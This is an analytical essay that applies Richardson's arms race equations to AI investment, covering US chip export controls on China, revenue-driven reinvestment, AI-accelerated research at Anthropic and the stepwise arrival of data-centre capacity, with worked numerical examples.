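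JPMorganChase also finds that the two governments have different priorities, the United States favoring the most advanced models and China the spread of cheaper ones throughout its economy. A government can respond to its rival with a different strategy, as Aboughoushe argued about weapons and counter-weapons, and comparing total spending would not reveal that response.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre rejects the idea of an arms race in military AI spending. He notes that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the American defence budget, and prefers to call the rivalry a competition to adopt the technology. That small share is not evidence about k, because a small budget could still grow quickly in response to a rival's spending.

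Governments do seem to react to rivals when they set rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the idea of an arms race has produced a cycle of competitive deregulation, in which each country avoids constraints for fear of losing its lead. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that calling the competition an arms race helps to create one. It classes the rivalry mainly as a "latent" race, over resources such as chips, talent and industrial capacity rather than weapons. If the thesis is right, spending may lag behind the rhetoric, and a test that looks only a few weeks ahead would miss the connection.

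### Chip controls as a provocation

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls threatened China's plans, so they should have led it to spend more if it reacts as Richardson's equations predict.

China's main state fund for the chip industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. Another increase of 47% would have brought the third round to about 300 billion. By this rough comparison, the controls account for some 44 billion yuan, or $6 billion, over several years.

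Three rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison may understate the reaction. The United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, a few months before the second round, so part of the earlier growth may also have been a response to American pressure.

Alibaba made the biggest change with a known date in a Chinese company's plans. In February 2025 it promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. American controls had been in place for over two years by then, but DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had just become famous, and Chinese businesses now wanted AI. The timing suggests that Alibaba was reacting to a Chinese rival or to customers.

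There is better evidence that the controls changed what Chinese developers worked on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces the growth of open AI in China as the controls tightened, and finds more research on using compute efficiently and running models cheaply. It notes that both countries were encouraging open-source AI before the controls, so the openness was not simply a response to them. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviews more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, and reports that Chinese organisations were finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output as the country tried to offset the loss of chips.

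The United States has loosened its export controls as well as tightening them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contrasts this repeated loosening with the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. In January 2026, for example, the Commerce Department began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. In Richardson's equations, a smaller provocation should lead to a smaller effort, but China passed a Five-Year Plan with self-reliance as a priority.

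That resembles Rattinger's suggestion that countries respond to a rival's increases but not to its cuts. A simpler explanation, though, is that a government that has lost access to a supplier once may expect to lose it again, whatever the current rules are. Chinese planners who expected this had been proved right by November 2026.

### Chip controls as denial

Export controls do more than alarm China, because they also take away the means of building. Suppose the United States has level x and China has level y, and that American restrictions become tighter as the American level rises, reducing China's growth by cx. The second equation becomes

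dy/dt = (l − c)x − by + h

If c is greater than l, the coefficient on the American level is negative. China may be just as alarmed as before, but it builds less because it cannot get the chips.

In the earlier stable example, both sides settled at 50. If c is 0.5, China's net coefficient falls from 0.3 to −0.2, and the new equilibrium is about 26 for the United States and 10 for China. American spending falls too, because it is reacting to lower Chinese spending. One-sided denial can never cause a runaway race in this model, because kl is negative, so it is always less than ab.

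Events in 2026 illustrate the mechanism. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which "rattled Silicon Valley", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Within about a week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and distilling one of Anthropic's models. The same month, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company was planning a much larger successor and seeking more of Nvidia's advanced chips.

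BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule in November, effective on the 19th, to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting computers in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for shipping such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

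That week Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

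This is a closer match between action and effect than anything in the DeepSeek episode, but the effect has the opposite sign to Richardson's. Moonshot wanted more chips in July and had at least as much reason to want them in November, yet its recorded spending would be $150 million lower. The longer interval is only a forecast from unnamed people, and it depends on Moonshot losing all its overseas access. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, was already late with its next large model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

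Denying computing to one side can also help the other. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace lost Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. If the rule caused the fall, it made computing cheaper for American firms while keeping Chinese firms out.

The effect may change sign again over time. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said that the restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop its own faster. A study that covered both periods but assumed a constant coefficient could find an average effect near zero, which would wrongly suggest that China was not affected.

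China can also deny supplies to the United States. It dominates the supply of critical minerals, and JPMorganChase reports that this has made Washington reluctant to retaliate. If each side only reduced the other's growth, both reaction coefficients would be negative and their product would be positive again. If both are −0.7 in the example, the condition for stability fails because their product, 0.49, is greater than 0.25. The two sides' total settles down, but the gap between them grows by 20% a year until the side that is behind has nothing left. Mutual denial can therefore be as unstable as mutual alarm, though it would end with one side dominant instead of both holding enormous arsenals.

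### Equations written for AI

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) is a preprint that names Richardson's arms race model as an inspiration. Each of five countries has a level of development p and a level of investment q, which change every month. The country's return is

R = 10,000 × p × e^(1−q)

up to a limit of one billion, and its market share is its return divided by everyone's. Development normally grows by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × market share + 0.05q. Investment normally changes by a random amount, which is larger on average for a country with less than 10% of the market than for one with more than 30%.

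In the preprint's model, a country never reacts directly to a rival's investment, only to its own market share. Returns fall as investment, q, rises, because q has a minus sign in the formula, although the preprint describes them as growing. If a rival raises its q by 0.1, its return immediately drops by almost 10%, and faster development takes about 20 months to make up the loss. In the meantime, the other countries have larger market shares, so they tend to invest *less*. Countries respond more directly when one country's return comes close to the limit. Every country well behind it then sets its investment at 2, but so does the leader.

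None of the constants comes from data. In ten simulated runs, the United States reached "domination" ten times, China nine and Germany seven. The preprint defines domination as capturing almost all of the market's returns, yet in six of the runs three countries did so at once. It also reports −16 runs without domination and attributes the figure to a small counting bug. The program probably subtracted the 26 dominations from the ten runs. The results depend on arbitrary numbers and a contradictory definition, so they are not evidence about real countries.

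Later work is more careful, but it doesn't estimate a reaction between countries either. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, draw a diagram of causes and effects in which a rival's AI power may lead a country to invest in chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. The rival can respond by trying to degrade those resources, through anything from economic pressure to drone attacks on data centres. The diagram therefore covers provocation and denial, while Richardson's equations do not include both. But it has no numbers, and Clancy and Naugle write only that arms races might follow if governments focus on their relative power. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve as resources run short, and leave a working simulation for later.

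Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a full set of linear equations for two blocs, a leader and a follower. They describe the gaps between the two in technology, deployment and hardware, not the separate levels. With H for the hardware gap and I for the income gap, the hardware equation is

dH/dt = ψ + μI + λH

Here ψ is a constant, μ is the effect of the leader's higher income on its lead in hardware, and λ is the effect of the hardware gap on the gap's own growth. The blocs build more because they are richer, and the model has no separate term for fear. When two sides with the same k and a follow Richardson's equations, the coefficient on the gap between them is −(k + a). λ in Sytsma's model would therefore combine any reaction to the rival with ordinary wear, and estimating it would not reveal k.

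Sytsma runs thousands of simulations across wide ranges of values, which he takes from evidence where there is some and keeps within plausible limits elsewhere. In some simulations the follower catches up, while in others a modest lead grows into an income gap of a hundred to one. He finds that a follower that intervenes achieves far more by acting while the gap is small. Because he decides when and how the follower acts, he can measure what a reaction would accomplish, but he does not claim to estimate whether one would occur.

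*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites Richardson's model as the direct antecedent of its two equations. Those equations describe attackers and defenders in the financial system, so they are no guide to national spending. Economists have mostly treated AI rivalry as a research race instead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms watch and respond to each other's progress. In the paper's own model, rivals learn what a firm has developed only after a lag, when the firm deploys it. In Richardson's equations, such a delay in learning about a rival can slow a runaway race but cannot start one.

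*Power Couple?* comes closest to using data on investment. Three of its four numerical cases draw on conditions in the United States, China and the European Union from 2023 to 2025. Calibration, or choosing parameters so that a model resembles such conditions, doesn't test whether the model describes rivalry correctly.

Reactions among American firms could be estimated directly, but not yet reliably. Five firms over the fourteen quarters from the second quarter of 2023 to the third of 2026 provide 70 observations. If each firm can react differently to each of the other four, and has its own fatigue and grievance terms, those observations must be used to estimate 30 coefficients, and nearly all the series have risen together. Adding China and a measure of customer demand would make the estimates less reliable still.

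### The best case for a reaction and the best case against

The test on forecasts could miss a real reaction between the two countries. Microsoft was already warning about China before R1. If firms had expected strong Chinese competition and planned for it, a Chinese success would not have changed their budgets, just as the superpowers' budgets might not have responded to moves that each had foreseen.

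A rival can also affect spending through the government. Suppose fear of China persuades officials to speed up permits for data centres and power plants, or to drop a rule that would have slowed AI companies down. American firms would then build more, even if their managers thought only about customers and each other. In Richardson's equations this would appear as a lower fatigue coefficient a, so a researcher looking for k would miss it. The American government has made permits easier to get and cited the race with China as a reason. On this account, China helps the domestic race continue. The American government's reaction to estimates of Soviet spending also shows that beliefs about a rival can greatly change what a government itself spends.

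This argument holds only if the government's decisions made a large difference to total spending, and nobody has shown that they did. The boom began in 2023, before R1 and the 2025 plan. The one precise forecast published before R1 did not change after it. Customers and domestic competitors are enough to explain the growth. Chinese firms spend far less and have been limited by what they can buy.

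Present evidence suggests that the United States and China respond to each other's AI efforts more through rules than through spending. Washington restricted Chinese access to chips within months of Kimi K3, and China has put more emphasis on self-reliance as American controls have tightened. But the chip restrictions reduce China's buildup, and the emphasis on self-reliance has not yet produced a clearly measurable rise in spending. If k between the two countries is close to zero when x and y are measured in money, so is kl, and any runaway growth in AI spending has to come from inside one country or the other.

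## What slows or feeds an AI buildup from within

Richardson's fatigue term treats arms as a burden. A warship earns nothing, and its crew, fuel and repairs cost money every year, so a country with a large fleet has less left for new ships. A data centre also costs money to run, but customers pay to use it, investors lend against those payments, and the AI running in it can help develop the next model. If these gains outweigh the costs, a side builds faster the more it already has. The fatigue coefficient a is then negative, so the term −ax speeds up the buildup.

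### When fatigue is negative

Suppose a firm owns $100 billion of computing equipment that lasts six years, so about $17 billion of it wears out each year. If the equipment earns $30 billion a year after running costs and the firm reinvests all of it, the stock grows by $13 billion, and a is −0.13. If it earns only $10 billion, the stock shrinks by $7 billion, and a is +0.07.

Outside money can change the sign. Let e be the yearly earnings per dollar of equipment, w the share that wears out, and m the money investors add for every dollar earned. Then

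a = w − e(1 + m)

If investors match the $10 billion of earnings in the second case, the coefficient a falls from +0.07 to −0.03. The stock then grows, but it shrinks again if they stop.

A side with negative fatigue can keep building up without a rival. If its reaction coefficient is 0, its fatigue is −0.2 and its grievance is 10, the first equation becomes dx/dt = 0.2x + 10. Each side followed this same equation in the earlier runaway example, where fatigue was 0.5 and the reaction coefficient was 0.7. The level again reaches 86 after five years and 319 after ten, so nobody could tell from the levels alone whether fear or profit drove the growth.

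Negative fatigue also changes the test for stability. The system has two growth rates, whose product is ab − kl and whose sum is −(a + b). Stability requires both to be negative. The condition ab > kl only ensures that they have the same sign, so a + b must also be positive. Richardson could leave this condition out because he had assumed a and b were positive.

The table shows what happens to two identical sides without grievances.

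| Fatigue (a = b) | Reaction (k = l) | Is ab > kl? | Growth of the total | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | yes | −20% a year | −80% a year |
| −0.2 | 0 | yes | +20% a year | +20% a year |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | yes | +30% a year | +10% a year |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | no | +50% a year | −10% a year |

The second and third pairs pass Richardson's test but still grow without limit. In the third, an agreement that ended all reaction between the two sides would only slow growth from 30% a year to 20%.

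The gap between two identical sides always shrinks in Richardson's model, but here it can grow. If the third pair start at 60 and 40, they reach about 1,031 and 977 after ten years. The gap has grown from 20 to about 54, although the lead is now much smaller as a proportion. If neither side reacted to the other, they would reach 443 and 296, still in the ratio of three to two.

Negative fatigue on one side is enough to make the system unstable, because ab is then negative and cannot exceed kl unless one side's reaction coefficient is also negative. Suppose the leader has a fatigue coefficient of −0.1 and ignores its rival, while the follower has ordinary fatigue of 0.5 and a reaction coefficient of 0.3. The follower ends up with half of what the leader has, and both grow at 10% a year, which looks like mutual escalation even though only the follower is reacting.

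### Increasing returns

Negative fatigue is different from increasing returns, in which each further unit yields more than the one before. If a is −0.2, the thousandth unit adds 0.2 a year, just as the first did. Richardson's equations can represent negative fatigue by changing the sign of a, but they cannot represent increasing returns because they are linear in x and y.

In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, Brito and Intriligator (1999) argued that computers, electronics and software had given weapons production increasing returns. Richardson's model assumes constant or diminishing returns, and they thought this was reason enough to replace it. For example, if a guidance program costs $1 billion to write and each missile that uses it costs $1 million to build, 100 missiles cost $11 million each, while 1,000 cost $2 million each.

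They concluded that an arms race of this kind can have several stable equilibria, and that both sides may be better off at a lower one. A small change to the earlier stable example shows how a second equilibrium could arise. Each side's fatigue coefficient now falls from 0.5 to 0.35 once that side has 90 units, because large-scale production makes arms cheaper to build and maintain. The reaction coefficients remain 0.3 and the grievances 10. Two equal sides that start below 90 still settle at 50 each, but two that start above 90 settle at 200 each.

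Arms control works much better here than in Richardson's version, where two sides that disarm return to their earlier levels. If these two agreed to cut from 200 to 85, they would continue down to 50 on their own and stay there after the agreement lapsed.

The example also has an unequal equilibrium, with one side at about 94 and the other at about 76. The two sides have identical coefficients, except that the leader has passed the point where arms get cheaper. Smith takes Brito and Intriligator's argument to mean that increasing returns strengthen the dominant side in its chosen technology. The weaker side then has a reason to use a different technology, and Smith gives terrorist attacks as an example.

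AI has some of these features. A developer pays the large cost of training a model once, however many customers use it. Chinese developers, who have far less computing power, have turned to distillation and cheap open models, much as the argument predicts for a follower. American chip controls would have pushed them the same way, though. Brito and Intriligator also expected participants in a race to specialise and trade with each other. Google, for example, rents computers to Anthropic, a competitor.

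None of this establishes that returns in AI increase over the range that matters. Brito and Intriligator's result is also about the cost of producing weapons, and it does not settle whether each side reacts to the other. In the example with several equilibria, both sides react exactly as Richardson supposed.

### Revenue and reinvestment

Revenue is the best evidence that an AI buildup can help to pay for itself. Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026 and $11.6 billion over the next three months. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.95 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. More revenue also means more money for compute, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this as a flywheel.

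Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at 8 times a year in 2026. He points out that OpenAI has been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at about ten, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even without increasing returns.

When two firms grow at different constant rates, the growth rate of their combined revenue rises each year even though neither firm speeds up. If one starts with revenue of 10 that multiplies by 3.5 each year, and the other starts with revenue of 1 that multiplies by 10, their total multiplies by 4.1 in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third. An equation fitted to the total would show increasing returns that neither firm has.

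There was also some evidence of fatigue in the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 46%, compared with 147% the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The loss is consistent with either a positive or a negative *a*. If Anthropic needed the extra compute to serve existing customers, its costs were rising with its size, as fatigue requires. If it was preparing for later growth, it was reinvesting more than it earned, which would feed the buildup.

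Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Williams concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending. Anthropic is therefore relying on expected revenue to pay for its buildup, and if that revenue does not arrive, the commitments will become a heavy burden.

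AI revenue explains only part of the largest builders' spending. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 8% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital in the same three months. Those four have AI revenue of their own, and *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in cloud computing at two of them. But they also earn large profits from search, advertising and office software. They would earn those profits without any AI chips, so data centre spending funded by them belongs in the constant term g and is not evidence about a.

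Returns on invested capital at these firms have been falling. CFi.CN's *海外云厂商AI投入加速 云业务收入超预期* (2026) gives third-quarter figures of 6.89% for Microsoft, 3.43% for Google and 2.82% for both Amazon and Meta. Diminishing returns could explain the fall, but so could a lag, because firms pay for data centres well before customers use them. The brokers whose research CFi.CN cites expect the fall to be temporary. A loss on SpaceX shares also reduced Google's profit, and a legal settlement reduced Meta's, so these figures are a poor measure of what AI earns.

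### AI that helps to build AI

AI systems that help develop AI create a second kind of feedback, one that doesn't depend on customers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* used ratings from the company's own models to estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that this figure was close to zero at the start of the year, that Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work, and that more than 30,000 agents were working at once in August.

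The share of research work that AI does differs from how much it speeds research up. If AI took over 26% of the work and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). It would go faster still if AI also helped people with the remaining work.

Coding figures also need careful interpretation, because coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, discusses Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the researcher would get through 1.8 times as much work, and even infinitely fast coding would only double it. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all of them gave a gain above 2. The models assume that a line of code is worth as much as before.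 Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

The most direct outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

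That effect is large but uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis. It covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

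A doubling of the pace could be a single step, as when a factory buys better machines. Feedback requires more than that, because the pace has to go on rising as capability rises. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual equation for this. Writing A for capability and c for a constant,

dA/dt = cAʳ

When r is 1, this is Richardson's equation with no rival, no grievance and a fatigue coefficient of −c, and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, returns increase and A reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to literally become infinite, since some limit would intervene first. When r is between 0 and 1, A keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate.

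With c at 0.2 and A starting at 1, the three cases look like this:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |

In the last column, A becomes infinite after 25 years. After five years, though, the three columns differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. METR also had only one year of faster progress to study.

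According to Ord, r = 1 + λ − β when AI does all the research and the amount of compute is fixed. λ is below 1 to the extent that extra researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Returns increase only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives r = 1.2, the last column of the table, and a β of 0.8 gives r = 0.8, the first column. A here measures how efficiently AI uses computing power. People still lead most of the research at Anthropic, so the formula describes a situation that does not exist yet.

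The value of r also depends on how researchers measure capability. An index that rises by the same number of points every year has r = 0. But if every ten points correspond to a tenfold increase in something useful, measuring that quantity instead gives exponential growth, with r = 1, from the same data. Ord regards the choice of A as a serious unsolved problem. Measuring spending avoids it but misses gains in efficiency.

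### Fatigue and supply limits

Several costs grow with the size of the buildup, as Richardson's fatigue should, and depreciation is the clearest. If the big four spent $730 billion in 2026 entirely on equipment lasting six years, replacing that year's purchases alone would cost them about $120 billion a year. The equipment's useful life strongly affects a. In the example of the firm that earns $30 billion on $100 billion of equipment, a rises from −0.13 to +0.03 if the equipment becomes obsolete after three years instead of six.

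Interest works the same way, since a firm that borrows for each new data centre owes more with each one. People's time can also become scarcer as AI does more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review becomes the constraint as AI writes more code. This is fatigue on capability and would lessen if Anthropic came to trust AI reviewers.

Investors' doubts are harder to classify because they may grow with the sums at stake but can also arrive all at once. The Nasdaq had its steepest one-day fall since June shortly before the big technology firms reported results in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). The doubts had not slowed the firms by the end of that month, and Meta raised the bottom of its forecast for the year by $5 billion. A real loss of confidence would be abrupt.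 In the formula above, m would drop to zero and a could change from negative to positive within weeks, which Richardson's equations cannot represent because their coefficients are constant.

A supply limit has a different effect. Chip factories can make only so many advanced chips a year, and electricity companies can connect only so many data centres. These limits restrict how much a side can add in a year, and would restrict a newcomer with nothing as tightly as a giant. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers had been late in delivering capacity. The cut is not a sign of weariness, and Microsoft may well spend the $5 billion when the capacity arrives.

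Suppose a firm with 100 units wants to grow by 20% a year, but its suppliers can deliver only 15 units a year. Its level goes to 115, 130 and 145, so its growth rate falls from 15% to 13% and then 12%. Someone looking at the growth rates would probably mistake the supply limit for fatigue. Fitting Richardson's equation would also give the wrong answer, a grievance of 15 and no fatigue or reaction, because dx/dt is always 15. The firm's real coefficient on its own level is +0.2, which would show once the suppliers caught up.

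A supply limit would also hide any reaction to a rival. A firm that is already buying every chip it can get cannot buy more when a competitor releases a better model. This weakens the evidence from DeepSeek's release, since Alphabet was already short of cloud capacity then. But such firms can still bid higher prices or order further ahead, so a strong reaction should have had some visible effect on their forecasts.

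When two sides buy from the same suppliers, each side's purchases leave less for the other. If a factory makes 100 chips a year and one side takes 60, the other can have at most 40, however alarmed it is. The fitted reaction coefficient could therefore be negative even without export controls.

Local opposition can limit the pace of a buildup, or it can grow as the buildup does. A council that refuses permission for one data centre delays it or forces it elsewhere. Residents who object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills have more to object to as more data centres go up. If opposition spreads for that reason, it is closer to what Richardson meant by weariness than any of the financial constraints are.

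An AI buildup can also feed itself at first and slow down later. Ord gives the standard equation for an S-curve, dA/dt = cA − cA²/K, in which growth starts exponentially and levels off at a ceiling K. With c at 0.2 and K at 1,000, the level grows by 18% a year at 100, by 10% at 500 and by 2% at 900. A series that ended at 100 would show negative fatigue and almost no sign of the ceiling. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has considered a future in which progress follows such a curve or runs into shortages of energy or chips, and thinks this unlikely on the evidence so far. Even in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which AI improves itself without people, the amount of compute limits the pace.

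### The grievance term

For AI, "grievance" is a misleading name for the constant term g, because most of what belongs there is ambition. Even if no AI data centres existed, firms would build some if they expected customers to pay for them, and governments would build some for prestige or because a national plan required it. A plan that sets targets years ahead fits the term particularly well, because its effect doesn't depend on what anyone else builds in the meantime.

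Expected profit fits the constant term g less well, because only part of it is constant. If a firm expects to earn more because it already has a large network of data centres, that counts as negative fatigue. If it expects to lose its customers unless it matches a competitor, that counts as a reaction. Only the profit it would expect regardless of its existing data centres and its competitors' actions belongs in g.

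Such a constant push, Richardson's g, can explain the start of the American boom better than fear of China can. The boom began well before DeepSeek's R1, after ChatGPT revealed a large market for AI and so suddenly raised g.

But a constant g alone cannot explain the acceleration since then. If x is yearly spending, a constant g raises it by the same amount each year, and positive fatigue makes those increases shrink. By Vanguard's figures, the yearly increase in spending by the largest American firms roughly doubled in 2025 and is on course to double again in 2026. That requires negative fatigue, a reaction to rivals, or a g that firms revise upwards every year. The last could fit any series, so it explains little unless someone measures expected profits separately.

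A reaction to China is unlikely to be the main cause, because American forecasts moved little after DeepSeek's release. Reactions among American firms are much harder to distinguish from negative fatigue, because both make the national total grow at a rate proportional to its size.

A shock to one firm's revenue would help to show whether rivalry or feedback from revenue drives the buildup. If feedback from revenue drives it, a firm whose sales disappoint should slow down even while its competitors keep building. If rivalry drives it, the firm should keep pace for as long as it can borrow the money. Anthropic's third quarter is a first, weak test. Its revenue growth slowed sharply, yet MarketWatch reports that its spending commitments expanded. That favours rivalry or confidence in future profits over simple reinvestment, but firms negotiate such contracts long in advance, and Anthropic's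 revenue still grew by 46% in three months.

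## Whether an AI buildup is continuous

In Richardson's equations, each side can adjust its rate of arming at any moment, which is a fair approximation for whole defence budgets. But AI companies decide on a data centre years before it opens, and then a lot of computing power starts running within weeks. AI rivals may also be trying to reach a goal first, and the equations have no term for that.

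### How AI capacity arrives

Lead times grow with the size of the purchase. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years. As a rule of thumb, every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

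Recent construction times roughly agree. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put an American project at about three years (quoted in Paoli, 2025). Colossus, in Tennessee, is the main exception. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company was told to expect 24 months, finished in 122 days, and doubled the site's size in another 92.

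These dates are approximate. Epoch AI infers many of them from satellite images, and by default assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

The jumps are clear at a single site. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site had no computing power for the next 20 months, then gained 19,000 H100 equivalents when its first building opened in June 2025. It stayed at that level for eleven months, rose to 41,000 in May 2026 and reached 81,000 in August.

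Spending on such a site is smoother than its computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. If a company builds one gigawatt over two years and spreads the payments evenly, its capital expenditure rises by $22 billion a year from the start, while its compute stays at zero until the first building opens. (In practice the payments would be less even, because $30 billion of the cost is computing hardware, most of which the company would probably buy late.)

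Models also arrive in steps. DeepSeek's V3 took the equivalent of about 58 days on 2,000 chips to train. Moonshot has released a major model roughly every six months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, with several models in between. A developer's capability may improve steadily internally, but its rivals learn about most of the improvement when it releases a model.

### Why the total looks smooth

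*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, a 2026 summary of Epoch AI's figures, reports that the world total has kept up that pace since 2022. It grows by about 10% a month, which was roughly 1.6 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. In one of the largest jumps on record, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, grew by 220,000 H100 equivalents between December 2025 and March 2026, about as much as the whole world added in four days.

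An AI buildup can follow a smooth curve when many data centres open each year, even though each one adds capacity in a jump. If data centres open at random times, at an average of n a year, the number in any one year typically differs from that average by about √n. With an average of 4 openings a year, the typical difference is 2, or half the average. With an average of 400, it is 20, or 5%.

The growth looks smooth partly because Epoch AI bases its world total on chip sales and company accounts, so the total includes chips not yet installed in a building. Averaging also smooths growth less for a smaller side, because one building can be a larger share of its total. A building that opened at Horinger in August 2026 added 40,000 H100 equivalents, about 5% of what all Chinese companies had owned at the start of the year.

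The assumption that an AI buildup is continuous fails if many projects make large jumps at the same time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months because they used both more chips and better ones. Better chips come in generations, and most buyers get them from the same few suppliers at about the same time. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's next big design change, stacking circuits vertically, will not reach its AI chips until 2030. If China's total computing power depends on Huawei, it could therefore grow slowly for years and then speed up quickly.

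The capacity of the largest single site is the least smooth measure. Epoch AI fits the record with a line that doubles every seven months, but the record did not change from September 2024 to February 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected another jump in July, to 1.1 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2, and then no new record until October 2027. The fitted line would more than quadruple in those fifteen months. Companies may announce or speed up other projects before then.

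Amazon and Meta took the same record from each other three times between February and May 2026, but that doesn't show that they were reacting to each other. Sites of this size take more than a year to build, so each company must have planned most of each jump long before the other's jump happened.

### When jumps matter

To see whether jumps could change the outcome of a race, suppose that each side looks at both levels, chooses its rate of change and then keeps to that rate for T years. For two identical sides, the gap between them at the end of the period is

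new gap = [1 − (a + k)T] × old gap

With a = b = 0.5 and k = l = 0.3, the bracket is 1 − 0.8T. The gap shrinks toward zero only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, so T must be less than 2.5 years. If the two sides start at 60 and 40, the gap changes as follows, with a minus sign when the side that started at 40 leads.

| Decisions made | T = 1 year | T = 2 years | T = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
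| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | −12 | −28 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 39 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −4.3 | −55 |

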